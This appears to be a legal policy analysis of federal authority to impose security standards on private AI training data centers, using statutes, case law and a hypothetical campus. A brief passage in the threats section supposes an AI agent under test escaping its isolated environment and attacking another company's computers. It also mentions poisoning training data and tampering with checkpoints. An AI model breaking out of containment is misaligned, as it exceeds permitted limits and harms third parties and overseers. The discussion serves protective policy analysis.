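# Federal authority to impose and enforce security standards on privately owned AI compute facilities

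## The facilities, their owners and the security in question

A frontier training facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, that AI developers use to train their most capable models. The question is whether United States law, as of December 2026, lets a federal agency make the private owner of such a facility meet a security standard. A security standard here is a stated set of physical, personnel and computer protections that an inspector can check the site against. No federal statute found so far sets a general security standard for AI facilities. Several laws cover parts of the problem, and an agency may be able to use them against some owners in some circumstances.

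Most of those laws depend on a foreign connection. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert for data center developers, lists federal requirements that include review of foreign investment and real estate, a Justice Department program that limits foreign access to certain data, and export controls. An American company with American investors, customers and staff could fall outside all three. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 required protection against cyberattack and physical damage only at data centers intended wholly or partly for federal use. According to Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September*, the act was due to lapse in September 2026 and Congress was not working on a replacement.

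*The Invisible Backbone* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026) recommends that Congress empower the executive branch to set security baselines for AI infrastructure. This suggests that the group sees no adequate general power in current law, although an advocacy group's opinion is weak evidence on a legal point. Congress had not settled on a broader AI law by the start of December either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI models.

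### What a training facility contains

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, published a draft on the subject in July 2026. Its authors, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, divide the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Fast links join them within each rack and across racks, so that thousands of chips can work as one machine.
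- The data storage zone keeps the training data and supplies it to the accelerators.
- The access zone connects the facility to outside networks. It checks the identity of users and administrators and handles transfers of data in and out.
- The management zone is where administrators configure the machines, schedule jobs and watch for intrusions.

These zones are only part of the facility. Guo and Tomlinson leave out the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the personnel, and the equipment that manages power and cooling, which NIST intends to cover separately. A security standard for the whole site would have to include them.

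The most sensitive thing inside is usually the model itself. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it again. A long training run also produces many intermediate copies, called checkpoints, from which the run can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) draws attention to the double character of a checkpoint, which is both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. Operators cannot easily do without them, because at this scale, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. (The two documents are not fully independent, as Tomlinson also wrote the foundation's paper.)

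### What security must prevent

Theft of model weights is hard to detect during training. Ordinary data center security concentrates on traffic between the internal network and the outside world, but training also moves extremely heavy traffic between machines inside the network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the usual monitoring methods may not be feasible at such volumes. An intruder who has already reached the internal network may therefore attract little notice before trying to send the weights out. For high-security sites, Guo and Tomlinson mention capping the rate at which data can enter or leave as one countermeasure. Because the weights make a very large file, a low enough cap slows the theft and gives defenders time to detect it.

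An attacker can sabotage a facility without damaging the building, by poisoning the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, or by tampering with a checkpoint. Servers contain small controllers that let administrators manage them remotely, and an attacker who compromises this management layer can spread the damage across a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson note that even one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. An attack on power or cooling can stop the work altogether.

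Some of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the facility. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, describes how attackers could manipulate the scheduling of computing jobs to make one facility's electricity demand jump or drop by more than 100 megawatts, which could cause failures across the connected grid. This matters to the case for regulation because an owner already has a commercial reason to protect its own equipment, but much less reason to pay for protection against losses that its neighbors would bear.

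Insiders can do many of the same things using access their employer gave them. According to a report by the American Security Project, no federal rule requires security clearances or background checks specifically for people with access to AI data centers, although federal AI systems in commercial clouds must meet separate physical security requirements. The report also cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. It does not separate AI training sites from other workplaces, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to the risk at those sites.

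In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third in Bahrain damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Amazon's account. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

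Those were commercial cloud sites abroad, attacked during a war, and a standard requiring fences and guards would not have stopped a drone. The case is more relevant to where companies build and whether they keep spare capacity elsewhere. Inside the United States, the American Security Project considers domestic attackers more likely than foreign states, and reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against exposed equipment such as generators.

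A model can also act outside its permitted limits without any human intruder. For example, while a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, the agent might escape an environment the developer believed was isolated and attack another company's computers. Fences, guards and background checks would not prevent this kind of attack.

The same could happen at a training facility whenever its tenant lets a model execute code. The NIST draft covers the isolated environments that developers use to run such code, but its discussion of breakouts concerns a malicious actor who escapes from one customer's space into the shared hardware. A standard that also covers the model as a possible source of the attack would need to limit what the model can reach, and the developer largely sets those limits.

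### Owner, operator and tenant

Up to three companies may share responsibility for one facility. The owner holds the land and the building, the operator runs the computers, and the tenant is the AI developer that uses them. One firm may be all three. The Foundation for American Innovation analyzed only that simpler case, with a single owner and a single tenant, and acknowledged that other ownership models complicate security further.

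An agency can give a binding order only to a person whom the underlying statute covers, and the order does not automatically extend to that person's landlord or customers. If a statute covers the "owner or operator" of a facility, a developer that only rents computing time there might argue that it is neither. A statute about the handling of sensitive technology could instead reach the developer but not the landlord.

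Even a valid order faces a further obstacle if its recipient does not control what must be secured. For example, a landlord cannot encrypt model weights it has no access to, and a developer cannot build a higher fence on land someone else owns.

Contracts can close some of this gap. WilmerHale advises data center developers to allocate security obligations by contract, and a lease could likewise require the tenant to follow any security rule the government imposes on the landlord. But the agency is not a party to the lease, so if the tenant refuses, the landlord will ordinarily have to enforce the clause, and an older lease may not contain one.

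The law firm Wiley, in its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), reads the NIST draft as treating security in a facility with several tenants as a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators. That is a sensible division of technical work, but the draft is voluntary for private companies, so it places no legal duty on any of them. An agency that wants the full set of protections will need authority over each company that controls part of them, or over one company that can compel the others.

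### Which federal instruments bind a private company

Congress can impose duties directly on private companies by statute. A regulation is equally binding if the agency issuing it stays within the power a statute gives it. The agency must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments first. An executive order instructs the executive branch, and it binds a private company only where the President is using a power granted by the Constitution or a statute. Guidance gives an agency's advice or its reading of the law. It is not binding by itself, but a contract or regulation can make it so.

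Much of the federal activity of 2026 does not bind facility owners. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers, but the memorandum does not order owners to do anything. The June executive order covered in Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) creates a voluntary framework, and the accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. On the day of the accord, the President also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), that order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties.

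### The example site

A statute's reach is easiest to judge with a specific example. The hypothetical site used here is a 500-megawatt campus on private land. Company A owns it, cloud company B runs it, and developer C uses it to train its models. All three companies are American-owned, and none has a federal contract. The campus takes its power from the high-voltage grid and has no nuclear reactor. Some of the engineers who work there are foreign nationals.

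The three companies control different things:

| Company | Role | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Owner | Land, fences, guards, building, power and cooling equipment | Servers, networks, model weights |
| B | Operator | Servers, internal networks, management systems, its own technicians | The perimeter; C's staff and C's decisions about its models |
| C | Tenant | Model weights, training data, its own researchers, the limits placed on its models | The building, the cooling, the hardware |

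This is a hard case for the government. There is no foreign owner, federal landlord or federal customer, so an agency cannot use an investment review, a lease or a purchase contract to obtain better security. There is also no reactor, so the security requirements that come with a nuclear license do not apply.

The grid connection and the foreign engineers may give the federal government some authority over security. The grid connection raises the question of whether security rules for the power system extend to a very large customer. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

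Three variants each change one fact and keep the others:

- **Foreign investor.** A foreign company buys a stake in company A.
- **Federal lease.** Company A builds the campus on land that it leases from the federal government.
- **Pentagon contract.** Developer C agrees to supply the Pentagon with models that it trains at the site.

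## How to tell whether a statute gives the power

An agency that wants to impose a security standard on the example site must find a statute that authorizes it. Four questions show whether a particular statute will do:

- Coverage: does the text cover this kind of facility, or this kind of firm?
- Power: does it allow orders about security?
- Purpose: for what purpose may the agency use the power?
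- Enforcement: does the statute provide a means of making the owner comply?

A statute must pass all four tests. A law that requires data center operators to report cyberattacks, and fines those that do not, fails because it gives no power over the protections themselves. An operator could report every attack on time without making its servers more secure. A workplace safety law fails for a different reason. It allows detailed orders about buildings and equipment, but only to protect employees, so an agency could hardly use it to make a developer encrypt its model weights.

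An agency usually cannot fill a gap in one statute with a power from another, because the fines in an act normally apply only to breaches of that act. The answers may also differ for companies A, B and C, so the agency has to ask the questions separately for each.

### Why the President cannot supply a missing power

If no statute gives the government the power, the President cannot supply it by order. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952, during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9. President Truman feared that the strike would cut off steel for weapons, so on the evening of April 8 he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies complied under protest and sued.

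The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met those conditions, and the government itself called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman's power as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

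Justice Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately. Later courts have relied on his opinion more than on Black's. It sorts presidential action into three categories:

- Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the President and Congress may share authority and the outcome may depend on events.
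- The action conflicts with what Congress has expressed or implied. The President can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, less whatever power Congress has over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. An order imposing a security standard on the example site without a statute authorizing it would fall in the zone of twilight at best. Congress has not forbidden such an order, and its failure so far to pass a bill on AI facilities is not the same as its rejection of seizure power in 1947. But the President would still need some constitutional power of his own, and none plainly extends to the fences and servers of American companies on private land. Although a security standard is milder than a seizure because the owner keeps the property, it is still a rule for private conduct, and making those rules is Congress's job.

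The June 2026 memorandum and executive order do not claim otherwise. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the order expressly bars anyone from construing it as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models.

Political pressure can sometimes make companies comply even when the government has no legal power to compel them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for AI models, still unpublished in October, as a de facto licensing system. A company may have good reasons to go along with such a system, but if it later stops, a court will not make it continue unless a statute authorizes the agency to require it.

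### How courts read claims of new power in old statutes

Agencies seldom claim to act without any statute. More often they claim a new power under an old one, and courts have become less willing to accept this. Under the *Chevron* rule, set in 1984, courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's experience persuasive, and where Congress has left a choice to the agency, they check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

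Courts apply a stricter test, called the major questions doctrine, when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The agency must then show that Congress clearly authorized that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had read the Clean Air Act as letting it set emission limits that would push the power industry from coal toward gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court held that even if the statute's wording could support that reading, this was not enough for a power of that size.

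The same thing happened in several other cases:

| Case | Words in the statute | Power the government claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | To impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | To force a nationwide move away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" rules on student aid | To cancel $430 billion of student loans |
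| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate … importation" | To set tariffs on any product, at any rate, for any time |

The vaccine case is the closest to a facility security standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had clear power under its statute to set safety standards for employers and to fine those that broke them. It still lost, because the Court held that the statute's purpose was to address the dangers of work, while COVID-19 was a danger that people also faced everywhere else.

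The tariff case involved the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the government might also try to use for AI. IEEPA lets the President regulate dealings that involve a foreign interest after declaring an emergency. President Trump relied on it in 2025 to tax imports from nearly all trading partners, and the government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

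All six Justices in the majority agreed that the text of IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The act uses nine verbs for what the President may do, including "regulate," "compel" and "prohibit," but not "tax." No earlier President had found a tariff power in the act since Congress passed it in 1977. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

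The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous after this ruling. That is a fair reading of the votes, but an agency with a weak statute could still lose, because the three Justices who did not rely on the doctrine also rejected the government's interpretation.

The ruling does not by itself prevent the government from attaching security conditions under IEEPA. The Court accepted that to "regulate" ordinarily includes directing conduct by rule or restriction, but objected to extending the word to taxing. A requirement to isolate model weights from outside networks is a restriction, not a tax. The Court also declined to define the full extent of the President's power over imports. However, the act's requirement of a foreign interest is a serious obstacle at the example site.

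In deciding whether the tariffs raised a major question, Roberts looked at the money at stake, the breadth of the claimed power, and whether any earlier President had used the statute in the same way. He compared the tariffs with the billions of dollars in compliance costs in the coal case and the nearly $50 billion at stake in an earlier case involving landlords. A security standard for training facilities that covered fences, staff vetting and access controls at a small number of sites might cost much less. A standard strict enough to determine which companies could train models would amount to control of an industry, and an agency would probably need very clear statutory language to support it.

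*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine, together with other rules of administrative law, will require Congress to pass new legislation before agencies can regulate AI development. That conclusion is about a system in which developers need government approval to release a model. Such a system would require much more power than setting security requirements for a building and its computers, so the conclusion is less certain for a narrow security standard.

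### Whether national security earns more deference

The government could answer that protecting AI models from foreign theft is a matter of national security, and that courts should therefore read its powers generously. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case supports part of this argument. In his view, Congress often means to give the President wide authority and flexibility in foreign affairs and national security, so courts should not apply the major questions doctrine to statutes on foreign affairs in the usual way. There are also practical reasons for a generous reading, since Congress cannot foresee every threat and the executive branch may have intelligence it cannot disclose.

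Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes. The government had made nearly the same argument in the student loan case and lost. He repeated Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis.

His answer on foreign affairs was more limited. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the peacetime power over tariffs to Congress alone, so Congress would not hand it over in vague language. He left open how courts should treat other powers that affect foreign affairs. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of the opinion, so no majority of the Court has decided whether the doctrine applies to national security statutes.

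Even if such an exception exists, it would help the government little at the example site. The owner, operator and tenant are all American, and ordinary security at a domestic business falls to Congress under its commerce power. Truman's seizure failed even though it was connected to an actual war.

Courts tend to defer to the government's assessment of a threat. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Justices gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about the risk from Chinese data collection. Congress, however, had passed that law and named TikTok in it. A court might also accept that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal developer C's model weights, but it would still ask which statute lets an agency give C orders about them.

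### The EPA's water memorandum

In 2023, EPA tried to use the Safe Drinking Water Act to regulate cybersecurity. Under the Act, EPA makes rules for public water systems, and most states enforce those rules in its place. The rules require an inspection called a sanitary survey, usually every three to five years. Inspectors examine a system's water source, equipment, operation, and maintenance to judge whether it can supply safe water. If they find a significant deficiency, the state must make the system correct it.

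On March 3, 2023, EPA sent the states a memorandum saying that in these surveys they had to evaluate the security of any computers a water system used to control its pumps, valves or treatment. EPA reasoned that the rules already covered equipment and operation, and that a control computer was part of both. A serious cybersecurity weakness could therefore be a significant deficiency, which the water system would have to fix. Because EPA regarded this as an interpretation of existing rules, it skipped the usual public comments.

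Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. The states argued that EPA had created a new binding duty without the required public process, and that Congress had not given it this power. They could point to America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, in which Congress had directly addressed the cybersecurity of water systems. That act requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify to EPA that they have done so. It does not require this of smaller systems or make cybersecurity part of the sanitary survey.

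The Eighth Circuit stayed the memorandum in July 2023, which suspended it while the case continued. EPA withdrew it in October and went back to encouraging states to review cybersecurity voluntarily. The court never gave a final ruling, so the case is not a precedent on what the Safe Drinking Water Act allows. The four questions give a reasonable idea of what was wrong:

| Question | Answer for the water memorandum |
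|---|---|
| Coverage | Pass. The act applies to public water systems, although EPA was acting through the states. |
| Power | Doubtful. The survey rules mention equipment and operation but not cybersecurity, and Congress had dealt with cybersecurity separately in 2018. |
| Purpose | Probably a pass. An attacker who controls the treatment equipment can make the water unsafe. |
| Enforcement | Pass on paper. States could require systems to correct deficiencies, but EPA was relying on states that opposed the policy. |

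Proposing a regulation instead would have let EPA answer the complaint about public comment, but not the complaint about its statutory power. An agency that already inspects part of a data center, such as its backup generators or fire safety, would face the same difficulty if it tried to add the protection of model weights to its inspections.

### Published lists of possible powers

Lawyers have searched for suitable statutes before, though usually for purposes other than security standards. The longest list is in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), which ranks laws by how useful they might be for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of advanced models. The Defense Production Act ranks first, followed by export controls, IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection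 powers. The lower entries are an emergency provision of the Communications Act, reviews of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, and laws on copyright, competition and dangerous biological and chemical materials.

The ranking calls for caution because the Institute for Law & AI deliberately included laws that the government is unlikely to use and did not estimate whether each use would survive a lawsuit. The institute's short answer was that existing laws could not support a full licensing system.

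When the institute wrote in 2024, the government was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models, including how they protected their model weights. President Trump rescinded the underlying order in 2025. The act was due to expire in September 2025, so any use of it now depends on later action by Congress. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against the AI developer Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026).

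IEEPA looks weaker since the tariff ruling, at least for measures that go beyond its listed powers. Export controls have become more prominent. The institute expected new uses of them for AI in the near future, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to comply. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The order restricted who could use the models and did not address facility security, but it affected an American company's operations inside the United States.

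Ball and Frazier (2026) considered a shorter list of statutes in *Kicking the Tires*, published in May 2026 in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law. They asked whether the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or the Communications Act would let the President make developers submit their models for government testing before release. They found no clear basis for compulsory testing in the Defense Production Act, and quickly dismissed the other two because courts would probably not accept such stretched readings. They recommended voluntary testing instead.

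The two lists differ most over the Defense Production Act. The institute found the main public arguments against using it for AI reporting legally dubious, though it acknowledged that this use was unusual in peacetime. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, called the same use a significant overreach of presidential authority. Ball and Frazier are closer to Mercatus, where Ball is a research fellow. Part of the disagreement comes from the different powers in question. Collecting information about a company's security is one of the act's more familiar uses, but making a company hand over a model for testing is not, so a person could accept the first and reject the second.

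They also treat IEEPA and export controls differently. The institute counted IEEPA among its five most promising laws, but Ball and Frazier gave it little chance. Their shortlist left out export controls, and five weeks later the government used them against Anthropic. The omission makes sense for a study of compulsory testing, but it would be serious in a search for powers over facility security, since foreign engineers work at the example site.

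*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes presidential measures aimed at security itself, which is closer to the subject of this report than licensing or testing. It argues that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision, and it is more ambitious about the President's role than Ball and Frazier's voluntary plan. But its argument is about who should be responsible, and *Youngstown* still applies to how the President acts on it. He can direct federal agencies to share intelligence with companies or offer them help, but any measure that orders a private owner to do something needs a statute that passes all four questions.

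None of these lists was written for data center owners, and the two longer surveys of legal powers cover only briefly the statutes that already impose security duties on particular industries. The table below adds those statutes to the main candidates. The last column gives the question that, on a first reading, looks hardest for the government at the example site.

| Statute | What it provides | Hardest question at the example site |
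|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure provisions, including the Homeland Security Act | A definition of critical infrastructure, and federal help for its owners | Power: the help is mostly voluntary |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Duties to report serious cyber incidents | Power: reporting an attack does not require better protection |
| Federal Power Act, section 215 | Mandatory reliability and security standards for the high-voltage grid | Coverage: the campus is a customer of the grid |
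| Transportation and maritime security laws | Security orders for transport operators, pipelines and ports | Coverage: the campus is none of these |
| Atomic Energy Act | Security requirements for licensed nuclear facilities | Coverage: the campus has no reactor |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defense orders, and collection of information from industry | Power: an order for goods or services may not support a general security standard |
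| Export Control Reform Act | Licenses for exports, including deemed exports | Purpose: the controls concern foreign access, not security in general |
| IEEPA | Emergency controls on property with a foreign interest | Coverage: companies A, B and C are all American-owned |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Emergency powers over radio stations and certain devices | Coverage: a data center is not an obvious fit |
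| Foreign investment review law | Conditions on certain foreign investments | Coverage: it could apply only in the foreign investor variant |
| Federal procurement and land laws | Security terms in government contracts and leases | Coverage: they could apply only in the Pentagon contract and federal lease variants |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Action against unfair or deceptive business practices | Purpose: the commission protects consumers and competition, not national security |

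## What designation as critical infrastructure adds

Proposals to protect AI data centers often start with designating them as critical infrastructure. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Designation would give the companies at the example site a federal agency to work with and a stronger claim on federal help, but no agency would gain the power to order them to improve their security.

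### How a sector is designated

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, dams and financial services. Each sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal department assigned to work with owners in that sector. The President decides which sectors are on the list. Under the defense authorization act for 2021, the Secretary of Homeland Security must review the sectors at least every five years and recommend any changes. The President then has 180 days to act on them. Congress could also create a sector by statute.

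The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has proposed four tests for a new critical infrastructure sector. According to a summary by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the sector's assets must serve a common function, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the sector's risks adequately, and the sector must stand to benefit from federal coordination.

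The current list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024. The memorandum replaced a 2013 directive but kept the same 16 sectors.

It is not certain that NSM-22 is still in force, though there is no known repeal. In March 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to prepare new policy documents on infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) noted a year later that these documents were not yet available. CISA's October 2026 strategy, described in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026), still relies on sector risk management agencies. Repealing NSM-22 would not end these agencies' role, because Congress wrote their duties into the Homeland Security Act, at 6 U.S.C.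 665d.

### Where data centers already fit

None of the 16 sectors is named for data centers, but several cover part of one:

- Information technology is the closest fit for cloud company B and developer C.
- Communications covers the networks that connect the campus to the outside world.
- Energy covers the power system that supplies it.
- Commercial facilities includes real estate, so it might cover company A, although that sector is mainly about places open to the public.
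- The defense industrial base could include developer C in the Pentagon contract variant.

The American Security Project argues that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing data centers' risks and leading the response to an attack, because data centers fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. The gap is smaller than that at the example site, where Homeland Security already has some responsibility for all three companies because it is the lead agency for information technology, communications and commercial facilities. A separate sector for data centers would make that responsibility clearer.

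The legal definition depends on the effects of an asset's "incapacity or destruction," so it fits outages better than theft. A thief who copies developer C's model weights leaves the facility running. A training site could also sit idle for a month with little effect on anyone but its owner and tenant. The case for designation is stronger for data centers that run AI services for hospitals, banks and the military, and most of the examples from Americans for Responsible Innovation are services of that kind. The group's best argument for including training is that many products depend on a few models, so a flaw that an attacker plants in one of them could spread widely.

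### What the owner receives

Once a company belongs to a sector, the sector's lead agency becomes its regular contact in the federal government. The agency assesses risks across the sector, shares intelligence and threat warnings, and offers technical help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence among the benefits, which are often free. The June 2026 executive order on AI also directed CISA to help infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Its examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). Companies B and C have far more expertise than a rural hospital, so the most useful thing the government could offer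 them is probably classified intelligence about who is trying to break in.

The government keeps separate lists of the most important assets, so being in a critical infrastructure sector does not by itself give a company priority. Early attempts at these lists went badly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. A later program was more selective, with 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA told government auditors that the results were of little use. NSM-22 requires CISA to keep a confidential list of "systemically important entities", whose failure could cause harm across the country. Being on that list would matter more to the example site than being in a sector.

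CISA has limited capacity to help. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk*. In a wire report carried by EdexLive, the White House said in November 2026 that the agency had since added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* describes a new CISA strategy that concentrates resources on the systems whose disruption would do the most damage. The strategy would help the example site only if CISA ranked the site highly.

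In March 2025 Homeland Security ended the arrangement that had let government and industry hold confidential discussions since 2006. Its replacement, introduced in July 2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could add any of the three companies at the example site without waiting for the President to create a new sector.

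### The law that protects information sharing

Companies that report threats to the government or to each other risk lawsuits and the disclosure of their secrets. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those risks. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act protects companies that share threat information from antitrust claims and public records requests, and gives them legal protection for monitoring their own systems. Companies A, B and C have these protections without any designation. Sharing under the act is voluntary, and federal agencies may not use the act to demand information.

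The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is set to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress let it lapse in the fall of 2025, revived it that November, let it lapse again briefly, and then extended it twice, first to September 30, 2026, and then to the current date through a stopgap funding law. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

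If the act lapsed again, companies would have less reason to share what they know. Industry groups warned in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the act's protections. A lapse wouldn't reduce the government's power over private security, because the act doesn't grant any.

### Whether designation triggers security standards

CISA issues compulsory orders, called binding operational directives, to federal civilian agencies but not to private firms. It can require a department to repair a flaw in its software, but if company B runs the same software at the example site, CISA can only recommend the repair. It assesses a private facility when the owner asks, and the owner may ignore the findings. Congress has also let CISA subpoena records, usually from an internet provider, to identify the owner of a vulnerable device that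 it detects on the internet and that appears to belong to critical infrastructure. CISA can then warn the owner but can't require it to fix the device.

The American Security Project describes NSM-22 as a framework that triggers "security standards, and resilience requirements", and says each sector risk management agency has authority to set minimum requirements. The memorandum's text gives this some support. It makes requiring and enforcing minimum security "a primary responsibility of the Federal Government" and directs each agency to develop requirements for its sector.

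But the agencies must do this "consistent with their authorities", so they can use only the powers they already have. Where those powers fall short, NSM-22 directs them to prepare a request to Congress. It also ordered a review of the most serious gaps in the government's ability to require and enforce minimum security. Neither step would be necessary if designation conferred that power, and under *Youngstown* the President could not have conferred it by memorandum.

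Under the Homeland Security Act (6 U.S.C. 665d), a sector risk management agency supports risk management, assesses risks, coordinates the sector, helps owners share information, and assists with incidents and emergency planning. That section does not authorize the agency to issue orders to owners or fine them.

The American Security Project is therefore right about coordination but wrong about standards. Some sectors do have compulsory security rules, but those rules come from separate statutes that bind particular industries, and a company does not become subject to them by joining a sector. Designation could still support the use of another law. For example, the Defense Production Act counts "critical infrastructure protection" as part of national defense, but the government would need to find a suitable power in that act.

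### The 2013 attempt

President Obama faced the same gap in 2013. The Senate had failed to pass a cybersecurity bill the year before, so in February he used existing executive powers to issue Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to write a cybersecurity framework that companies could adopt voluntarily.

Section 9 of the order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The Secretary notified the owners confidentially, and an owner could ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order barred the Secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services.

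This exclusion might not cover the example site. A data center is not a product, and renting computing power to an AI developer is not a consumer service. The exclusion would fit developer C's chatbot better than the building where C trained it. Under NSM-22, the newer list of systemically important entities also serves as the section 9 list, and the memorandum's description of that list does not repeat the exclusion.

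Section 10 required agencies that regulate infrastructure security to report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the new framework, and whether their existing rules were sufficient. In May 2014 the White House announced that the agencies' answers supported keeping the voluntary approach. EPA, one of the agencies that took part, issued its water memorandum nine years later.

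### The duty to report incidents

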